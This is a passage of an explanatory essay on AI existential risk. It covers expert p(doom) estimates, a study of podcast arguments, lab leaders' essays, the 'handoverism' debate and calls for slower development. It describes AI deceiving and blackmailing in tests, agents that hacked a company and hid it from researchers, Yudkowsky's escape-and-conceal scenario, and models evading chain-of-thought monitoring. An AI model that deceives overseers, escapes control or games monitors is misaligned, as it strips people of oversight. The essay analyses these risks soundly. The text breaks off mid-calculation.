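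LeCun calls any p(doom) a wild guess, but Axios reports that he told interviewers doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He explained why in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of Fridman's interviews, sets out his argument claim by claim. He expects superintelligence to arrive by degrees, with engineers first building something as smart as a cat, putting guardrails on it, and working upwards. He again compares AI with aircraft, arguing that engineers made turbojets safe over decades without first discovering a general principle of safety. He expects many groups to be building AI at the same time, so good systems can be used against any that go rogue. He also thinks people's own AI assistants will block other systems' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

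This argument is less reassuring about current AI than it seems. LeCun was describing "objective-driven" systems, in which engineers write explicit rules such as obeying humans, and he said that large language models cannot be controlled this way. Companies have since built their most capable agents on language models. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, so he too has a commercial interest in the debate.

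Andrew Ng's main objection, which he made to Fridman in 2020, is that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. He also said that AI would increase inequality and concentrate power. His objection has force if time and money are scarce, but it isn't an estimate of the risk from AGI, so someone could agree with him about jobs and still have a high p(doom).

### Heads of AI companies

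Dario Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure Axios repeats in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He seems to have moved to the top of his earlier range, but the later phrase is vaguer and could cover milder disasters, and neither remark includes a time span. His other statements are better evidence that he became more worried. In July 2023 he feared that within two or three years a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules, could be a matter of life or death. In January 2026 he judged that people were considerably closer to real danger than in 2023.

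Musk's estimates of a bad outcome have mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. ControlAI also quotes him saying in January 2026 that he was confident AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He does not expect people to control such machines, so the 90% chance of a favourable outcome he gave in September must mostly cover futures in which people are no longer in charge.

Demis Hassabis has mostly described his view in words rather than as a probability. In 2018 he called himself "in the middle" on existential risk. He expected AI to benefit humanity more than anything before it but wanted much more research on how to control it. In October 2023 he said the world should take the risks as seriously as climate change and respond faster. In February 2025 he called it "insane" to say there is nothing to worry about, arguing that AI is powerful, can do good or harm, and isn't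 fully understood by anyone.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. He expected the then-current way of aligning AI, in which people judge a system's behaviour, to fail once AI was too smart for people to judge. In 2019 he had compared the danger to the way humans harm animals without hating them. He later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, so he presumably believes someone can find a better method.

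Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said in May 2023 that he had not met anyone in the AI laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. People worried about AI may be more likely to talk to Tallinn, so the people he has met may not be representative of laboratory staff.

### Why lists of p(doom) mislead

Websites and newsletters often list these estimates together. JLW Newsletter (2026) gives Hinton 10–20%, Bengio about 20% and LeCun less than 0.01%. It also quotes LeCun, who considers such numbers meaningless, as saying that extinction from AI is less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. The quoted remark doesn't include the time span or the estimate of asteroid risk needed to convert it into a percentage.

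The full wording of the estimates shows how little some of them have in common.

| Speaker and date | Event | Time span or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, February 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Next 20 years | 10% | AI Impacts |
| Hinton, June 2024 | "The existential threat" | None given | Over 50% | ControlAI |
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Next 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
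| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | About 20% | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% | If Anyone Builds It |
| Krakovna, 2023 | Krakovna herself dies from AI | Before 2100 | About 20% | If Anyone Builds It |
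| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | ControlAI |
| Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, August 2025 | Extinction-level disaster | None given | 12% | ControlAI |

A ranking of p(doom) estimates can list Hinton, Bengio, Paul Christiano and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at 20%, though each was talking about a different event. It could equally list Christiano at 46%. Both of his figures apply to the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, a condition that a single column of percentages leaves out. When Jan Leike was asked for his p(doom) in 2023, he agreed with the interviewer's own range of more than 10% and less than 90%, which can't be ranked against single figures.

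Compilers also keep figures that may be long out of date. Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. Shane Legg's answer from 2011 still appears beside estimates made after ChatGPT. By September 2026, Christiano, who had long expected gradual progress and safe AI, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He said this as he took up a safety role at OpenAI. His percentages from 2023 may no longer reflect his view.

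*If Anyone Builds It* publishes such a list itself but objects to the exercise for another reason. A high p(doom) can mean that people can't prevent a catastrophe, or that they could but won't. If most experts mean that people won't act, and the public hears that nothing can be done, people may give up and make the forecast come true. Hinton's remarks in November were about a lack of effort, so a bare percentage would leave out the part of his message that people could act on.

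Readers can also misjudge how alarming a number is. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, people outside the field took it as a safety warning. They were right, because someone who is very unsure whether everyone will die is still describing an enormous risk.

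### Where the two sides disagree

Truong and her co-authors tried to find the exact claims that divide hopeful speakers from worried ones. The first version of their study, from December 2025, drew on 463 episodes of Fridman's podcast. Two AI models separately broke down what guests had said about AI into conclusions and supporting claims, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models classed each claim as a present fact, a forecast, a statement about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. They also added unstated claims that a speaker's argument needed.

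They then paired hopeful and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. If one person could consistently hold both, the pair did not count as a disagreement. For the remaining pairs, the models looked for the claims that clashed and tested which clashes were roots, meaning that if the two speakers settled those, other clashes would disappear. A revised version, based on more episodes, compared 9,182 pairs on existential risk and found a disagreement in 7,526.

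Truong and colleagues concluded that disputes about existential risk are mostly about how far designers can anticipate what an advanced system will do. Hopeful speakers think people can design its behaviour, while worried speakers expect it to develop behaviour nobody designed. The two sides hardly disagreed about values. In the first version, executives were somewhat less likely than academics to draw pessimistic conclusions, though the difference was only marginally significant.

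One case pairs Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist. Andreessen argued in 2023 that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and so are closer to religion than science. He also found them contradictory, because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. In an interview a few months earlier, Yudkowsky had said that because developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, a capable enough system could find a security flaw, get out, hide its escape and improve itself unobserved until it could kill everyone. The models found four disagreements between the two men. The two root disagreements were whether such arguments are testable and whether the escape story is coherent.

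Events have since weakened Andreessen's first objection. Ma reports that Hinton noted that the OpenAI agents that hacked the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked out how to collaborate and had deceived the researchers to hide their actions. The agents did not come up with the task themselves, because people had told them to exploit a software flaw. But Yudkowsky's story includes this kind of break-in and concealment, and people can evidently test for both. The most important step in the story, in which an AI secretly improves itself until it can kill everyone, has not happened.

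The models handled less well the charge that a brilliant system pursuing a foolish goal is a contradiction. They treated Yudkowsky's escape story as a reply, but the story explains how an AI could get out, not why it would have such a goal. A better reply is that the system may understand what people want and be pursuing something else. The study had to construct the debate from separate interviews, in which Andreessen and Yudkowsky were not answering each other.

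The study has other limits. The guests on one podcast, about 88% of them men, are not a representative sample of the field, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that AI models had extracted from 30 interview summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. AI models had also written the summaries, so the students would not have caught errors in them. The researchers had refined their instructions to the models over many rounds of testing on the same podcast.

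Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts his p(doom) at 99.99%. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a hundred years or more without a bug while changing its own code, and that no proof could guarantee this. Hinton has attributed a similar figure, 99.999%, to Yudkowsky, but a response on the website for Yudkowsky's book says this would be "an insane degree of confidence".

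Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but doom follows only if the danger persists. Suppose there is a constant 1% chance of a fatal failure each year. The chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after a century and passes 99.99% after 917 years. LeCun expects engineers to keep reducing the risk as they learn. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The rates are invented, but they show how two people could agree that no AI is perfectly safe and agree about next year's risk, yet have p(doom)s at opposite ends of the scale.

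Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a dangerously intelligent system that goes wrong will leave nobody to learn from the mistake and try again. Hinton partly agrees. He said in January 2026 that there is probably no coming back if AI takes over, and like Yudkowsky he expects AI to develop harmful subgoals that nobody gave it. He is more hopeful mainly because he thinks people might learn to make AI care about them before it takes over.

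Worried researchers also disagree about what would help. Hendrycks's estimate depends on how well countries coordinate, so better coordination could lower it. Yampolskiy does not believe that coordination among those building superintelligence would make it controllable, and he wants hard limits on developing self-improving AI.

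## Essays by laboratory leaders on what AI will bring

Between 2023 and early 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published six essays for a general audience about what AI will bring. All three described an enormously better world, but they disagreed about what has to happen first. Unlike someone answering an interviewer's question in a few seconds, a leader writing an essay chooses the subject, revises the wording and can have colleagues and lawyers check it. An essay is therefore good evidence of the position a leader wants on record and weaker evidence of what the leader privately believes. Omissions also matter more than in an interview, because the leader had time to include the missing point.

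### Altman's three essays

Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that advanced AI could bring abundance, a much faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge, provided the change came gradually. OpenAI would release weaker systems first, so that people and governments could adapt and the company could learn from its mistakes. Later, developers might need outside reviews before training new systems and might have to agree to limit the computing power they used. The essay discusses risks at about the same length as benefits. Altman acknowledged that some people in the field thought the dangers were fictitious, but wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He did not think society could or should stop the technology forever, because the potential benefits were so great.

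He also argued that starting early is safer. If researchers held back for years while the world's stock of chips grew, whoever built AGI could run it on a huge amount of spare hardware, and its abilities might jump. Developers who start early use the hardware as it arrives, so each step is smaller. The argument fails if the developers themselves are causing the stock of chips to grow so fast.

In *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days". He looked forward to a personal team of AI experts for everybody, tutors for every child and eventually a repaired climate. His condition for a good outcome had changed since 2023, and was now that the world build enough chips and power stations. Otherwise, he wrote, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fought over and mainly rich people used. He wrote very little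 about risk. He conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but the one harm he described was disruption to jobs.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* followed in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He said developers should first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. By his account, the takeoff had started before alignment was solved. His example of a misaligned system was the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, a much milder danger than those he had in mind in 2023.

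Altman's forecast in that essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights has held up well. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that in November an AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. An accurate forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't show that he is right about whether AI will turn out well.

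In September 2026, Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Yet these essays alone would suggest that he had largely stopped worrying by 2025. They probably gave less space to risk over time at least partly because of what he wanted them to do.

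### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, is the shortest of the six. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, make things, have adventures and be a better friend. He thought a good outcome depended on who directed the technology. He contrasted his plan with those of unnamed others in the industry, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. He discussed safety in only a couple of sentences, promising to be rigorous about new risks and careful about which models Meta let others download.

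Zuckerberg's plan assumes that superintelligence will be aligned, but even if it were, people could still misuse it once everyone had it. He said Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, and took this as a sign that superintelligence was in sight. Sixteen months later Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said he found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

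### *Machines of Loving Grace*

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, Amodei asked what would happen if the world gained "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He argued that intelligence can't speed up everything, because experiments take time, some data do not exist, and laws and habits get in the way. So although the machines might think up to 100 times faster than people, he expected biology to advance only roughly ten times faster than usual, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

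A simple calculation shows why the two speeds differ. Suppose a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for things that no amount of thought can hurry, such as cells growing. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project takes

0.10 + 0.90 / 100 = 0.109

of the original time, so it goes about nine times faster. The tenth is an invented figure, and Amodei's estimate depends heavily on what the real one is.

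He covered biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and government, and work and meaning. He imagined AI defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. He was less sure about politics, and saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy in the way it would favour health. He thought democracies would have to get and stay ahead. He acknowledged that he was speculating about work.

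Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" deliberately leaves out most of the risks. It describes the world after people have dealt with them, without predicting that they are likely to succeed. Readers who quote the essay as proof of his optimism omit that condition.

### What two of the essays have in common

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay is about a thousand words of flat declarations, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and constantly qualified. Barkett chose them because they were the same kind of text, written within the same few weeks by the heads of rival companies with different attitudes to risk. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, in which a reader examines what a text includes and leaves out, and how its wording supports the position of the person who wrote it. Barkett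 studied each essay separately and then looked for features they shared.

Both laboratory leaders say they are not prophets but still make prophecies about AI. They present AGI as the next stage of human history, not as something people could decline. They admit real risks but tell a hopeful story overall. Altman, for example, conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, then immediately said that the benefits were so tremendous that people owed it to themselves to deal with the risks. Both leaders also present laboratories like their own as essential to a good future, without describing them as businesses.

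Barkett thinks the essays help build a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a desirable future that comes to look like the only one available. The writers don't argue against a slower pace or against letting different institutions lead, because they never consider these options. Barkett attributes this pattern to the writers' position as heads of frontier laboratories, because the two told the same kind of story even though rivals have good reasons to sound different. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may also have played a part.

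The two texts show that the same pattern can appear in essays with very different styles. They don't show that running a laboratory causes it, because the comparison includes no essay by anyone who doesn't run one. Ray Kurzweil was calling such technologies inevitable in 2000, when he had no frontier laboratory to promote. Both texts are also hopeful essays, so it is unsurprising that they present the risks as part of a hopeful story. The prediction that AGI is inevitable could be convenient for a chief executive and still be correct.

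Amodei's next long essay is outside the sample, so it can serve as a rough test. He still called the arrival of powerful AI inevitable, but this time the whole essay was about risk.

### *The Adolescence of Technology*

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the coming years a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and doubted that existing institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. He still thought the world he had described in *Machines of Loving Grace* was possible, and wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Four months earlier he had put the chance that things go really badly at 25%, so by good odds he may have meant about three in four.

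Amodei returned to his country of geniuses and asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when it appears. The country has 50 million inhabitants and takes ten actions in the time a person takes one. Amodei listed five worries. The country might have hostile goals of its own. It might follow instructions, including those of terrorists who want to kill on a huge scale. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it is peaceful, it might put most people out of work or concentrate wealth. Finally, the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody has foreseen.

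Amodei argued against two opposite positions on the first worry. One is that AI systems can't turn against people, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner can, because developers train them to follow instructions. He answered that systems had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and that developers grow these systems more than they build them. The other position is that AI will inevitably seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal, as in Russell's coffee robot example. In the version Amodei described, a system learns that power is useful by training on many different tasks, then applies this to the real world.

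Amodei called this a vague argument mistaken for proof. He wrote that it assumes a system pursues a single narrow goal with total consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models are psychologically messier. Models learn many humanlike characters from the text they train on, and later training mostly selects among them. He still worried about a more modest version of the argument, in which models behave strangely for many reasons and some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate everyone else.

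### Objections from safety researchers

Several safety researchers replied that Amodei had misstated the case for misalignment. That case does not need a system with one goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that he and others had used a machine that wants only paperclips because it makes the reasoning easy to follow, and that a superintelligence wanting a hundred things would behave in much the same way. Suppose a system has *n* goals and gets √*x* of value from spending *x* resources on each. If it divides *R* resources evenly, it gets

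*n* × √(*R*/*n*) = √(*nR*).

The total rises with *R* no matter how many goals there are, so the system always has a reason to take more. A long list of goals protects people only if it includes their welfare and gives it enough weight.

Some readers defended Amodei, arguing that a system trained to write software might never consider taking over the world, even if it could work out that doing so would help it finish a program, because its training shaped it to think about code. They added that plenty of capable people pass up chances for power. The critics answered that a system able to do the extraordinary things the companies want would have to be good at finding effective plans in general. They also argued that if one laboratory built a restrained system, another could build a more ruthless one that outperformed it.

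The critics are right on the narrow point, because Amodei attributed to them an assumption they don't need. He is right that an incentive to seek power doesn't prove a particular system will act on it, and his evidence about how current models behave is relevant. But the dispute is about far more capable systems, which neither side can yet test.

Critics also objected that Amodei ended his account too soon, because a country of geniuses would presumably start building something smarter than itself. Amodei expected this too, writing in the same essay that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors without people. Most of the essay therefore deals with a stage that he had reason to think would be short. The best defence of this focus is that people have to get through that stage first, and that AI systems that really cooperate at that level could help with what comes next.

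The disagreement about slowing down was sharper. Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is so simple that somebody will follow it given enough data and computing power. He said authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democracies held back, and that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement to hold back such valuable technology. He preferred to deny those states advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead and therefore time to be more careful. He also warned that drastic rules often backfire and provoke a backlash when the evidence for them is weak. He wanted companies to disclose more and governments to start with limited rules, though he saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary.

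Amodei's critics saw a double standard in his asking for humility about predicting how AI systems will behave while being confident about how governments would behave in a situation he himself called unprecedented. They pointed out that large training runs need enormous numbers of chips, which come from a few factories and are hard to hide. They also argued that rival states might agree to a treaty if someone seriously offered one, particularly after a frightening accident.

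One of them estimated how much time a freeze might buy. Suppose the computing power used in training grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods are worth another threefold, figures close to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Together they give 13.5-fold growth. If dangerous AI would otherwise be five years away, and governments froze training runs at their present size, better methods alone would get there in

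5 × ln 13.5 / ln 3 ≈ 11.8 years,

so the freeze would buy almost seven years. The result is sensitive to the second figure. If AI systems helped researchers to find tenfold gains in methods each year, they would reach the same level in under six years despite the freeze. On the other hand, researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a freeze would slow them too. None of this shows that a treaty is achievable, but seven years is a lot to dismiss as untenable.

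Amodei has since moved. On 30 November 2026 he called for a "speed limit" on AI development, as Landymore reports.

### Handing decisions to AI

The critics of *The Adolescence of Technology* feared AI that takes control against people's wishes. In November 2026 the argument shifted to whether people should give up control willingly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, used the term "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that he would not choose rule by a benevolent machine, but that he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Scott Alexander, the blogger who listed worried researchers in 2015, was more positive. He would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that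 it was fully aligned.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so the estimate is best treated as an impression from conversations. Still, it shows that a person can tell a friend that AI will turn out well while expecting an outcome most of the public would hate.

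*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees argued that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people ought to drive much less, and that it would likewise be irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge of medicine or disaster prevention when AI does it better. A company slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, had described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

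Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had suggested in 2024 that AI systems would one day lead research laboratories and give orders to people. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

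Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro reports that he compared government by AI with autocracy, arguing that an autocrat may decide faster but people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to a person or a machine. He distinguished governing from tasks he was happy to see automated, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing an entire program. Even for those tasks, he wanted limits if automation threatened severe job losses or if AI began building its successors without proper supervision. 凤凰网 adds that he repeated Anthropic's position from earlier in the month that it would not be safe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding. Axios stood by its story.

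The distinction between governing and doing a task is sound in easy cases, such as a machine designing a drug, which takes away nobody's vote. It is harder to apply when AI systems do many of a society's tasks. If they run the research, write the software and manage the banks, elected politicians may keep every formal power but no longer understand what they are deciding about. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described his biggest fear as a world in which people have no idea what is happening any more. Amodei's passage about distributing resources is the hardest to reconcile with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as a possibility and not a recommendation.

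Readers of Amodei's earlier work disagree about whether to believe his denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public, and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Anthropic's Jan Leike also disowned the handover view. Williams does not believe the denial, and thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The public record fits Mowshowitz's reading of Amodei better, but it can't establish what Amodei's employees think. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected instead that praising democratic control is inconsistent with racing to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for that project.

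Altman and Wang had been arguing the opposite. Wang wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said on 18 November that he and Greg Brockman both thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He thought it could happen by accident as well as by design. He had also told an interviewer that rumours that others considered alignment solved made him nervous. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes his question "aligned to whose values?". This is a good reply to anyone who would hand control to a well-meaning machine, because people disagree about what a good world is and the machine would have to favour some views over others.

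Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they talked about human control while selling products that automated work just as much as Anthropic's. The timing gives some reason to suspect the motives of both sides. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, as a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) records. This gave its rivals a reason to make it look sinister and Amodei a reason to deny that it was.

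### *The Silent Consensus* and the case for keeping control

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who leads OpenAI's small Strategic Futures team, gave the fullest argument against handing control to AI. He first made it in a lecture at Harvard in October, and OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) on 18 November with a note that the views were his own. Ball says people in the industry largely accept that AI will surpass them and gradually take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

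Ball thinks the intuition has a poor record. He argued that if someone had described today's AI systems five or ten years ago to people who held it, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and complained that the industry has no positive vision of what institutions should look like. But he admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat companies run by people, society may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

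*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence through a long series of choices that each looked sensible, even if no AI rebels and no one favours handing over control. Economies and states have served people reasonably well, it argues, because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. Once machines do these things better and more cheaply, firms and governments that still rely on people fall behind those that don't. These pressures also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and culture, which makes it harder to vote for protection.

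Ball's evidence about jobs shows that displacement has come more slowly than some people expected. That would be true in the early years of either future, so it doesn't refute this argument. His case would be stronger with evidence that firms with people in charge keep beating their competitors once AI can do nearly everything their managers do.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets relative to people, and developers should have to show that safeguards are adequate before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes saw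 this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a threshold can stop a developer if someone independent judges the safeguards. But Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, and such limits do little to constrain a company that decides for itself when it is confident.

If superintelligence is too smart for people to judge, as Ilya Sutskever expected, people would have to rely on other AI systems to keep it under control. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed roughly that. Aligned systems would monitor the rest and stay far enough ahead to prevent any misaligned system from becoming capable of endangering the world. He expects people to lose control quickly on the present course, and his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress that he does not know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that the laboratories know handing control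 to AI is unpopular and a bad solution but have nothing better. The only alternative he considers less doomed is not to build superintelligence.

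## Laboratory leaders who ask for slower development

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked for much the same thing six days before Amodei did. Amodei and Pachocki mostly gave reasons that safety researchers had given for years, but they added evidence from inside the laboratories that AI was speeding up its own development and that one of the main ways of checking on it was becoming less reliable.

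Both men wanted pacing, and neither asked for AI research to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Laboratory employees had used the term "pacing" in an open letter that July, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AI above a set level of capability first appears in a country or in the world. This is a stricter standard than Eth's, which would let a company train better models all year as long as it avoided a sudden leap in capability.

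### Amodei's halfway position in June

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he thought AI might be only a year or two from what he calls a "country of geniuses". Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety tests, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Experience with its own safety policy had also made it wary of fixed lists of requirements. Such a list could direct 95% of the effort to measures that hardly mattered and still miss some of the largest risks.

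He now thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten computer security worldwide. He wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

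These rules could delay a product, but a company could presumably keep training stronger models and using them in its own research while it waited. Amodei wrote that AI might soon look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material, and that governments might then need tougher measures, but he did not want to adopt them before the evidence supported them. In medicine he wanted regulators to move faster, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. So in June he wanted the state to be able to stop a dangerous model, but he wasn't yet asking anyone to slow AI progress.

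### Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night at OpenAI's office in mid-2023, after early results had convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The two tried to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondered how to alert people. By September 2026 he strongly expected that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He based this on internal results that the essay doesn't describe. He also warned that AI could become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it didn't match them at everything.

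Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. A system has goal alignment if it tries to do what someone asks. It has value alignment if it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. If a head teacher asks an AI agent to raise a school's exam results, goal alignment gets the agent to work on the results, and value alignment keeps it from altering the marks in the school's database, even if nobody thought to forbid that. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, because an agent that really cares about a goal has to work out what the person wanted. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

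The hard part is generalisation, or how a system applies what it learned in training to new situations. The agent that ran to the coin's old location was a very small-scale example of poor generalisation. As AI gets smarter, people give it more abstract work in settings less like its training, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what it will do there. Pachocki adds that AI systems must keep their values whether or not they believe people are watching, which is difficult to test through observation.

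Pachocki finds weaknesses in both main training methods. The first is to reward good behaviour, usually by having another AI compare a model's actions with written rules. This can work very well on average, but it depends on training that covers enough situations. The second is to choose what a model reads early on, or to draw out a well-meaning character it has already picked up from text. Pachocki says that enough training on very hard objectives can undermine that character, because the model learns to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective. This is a reason to doubt that the humanlike characters models learn, from which Amodei had taken some comfort in January, will last.

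If developers can't predict how a model will behave, they have to check its behavior. OpenAI hoped to do this mainly by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out. If training rewards only the result, a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning product, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would later be tempted to train that reasoning to look nicer.

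Pachocki says this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more than before without writing anything down. He hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that look directly at a model's internal activity.

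A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one new model in five is misaligned, and monitoring catches 90% of those without any false alarms. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned anyway is

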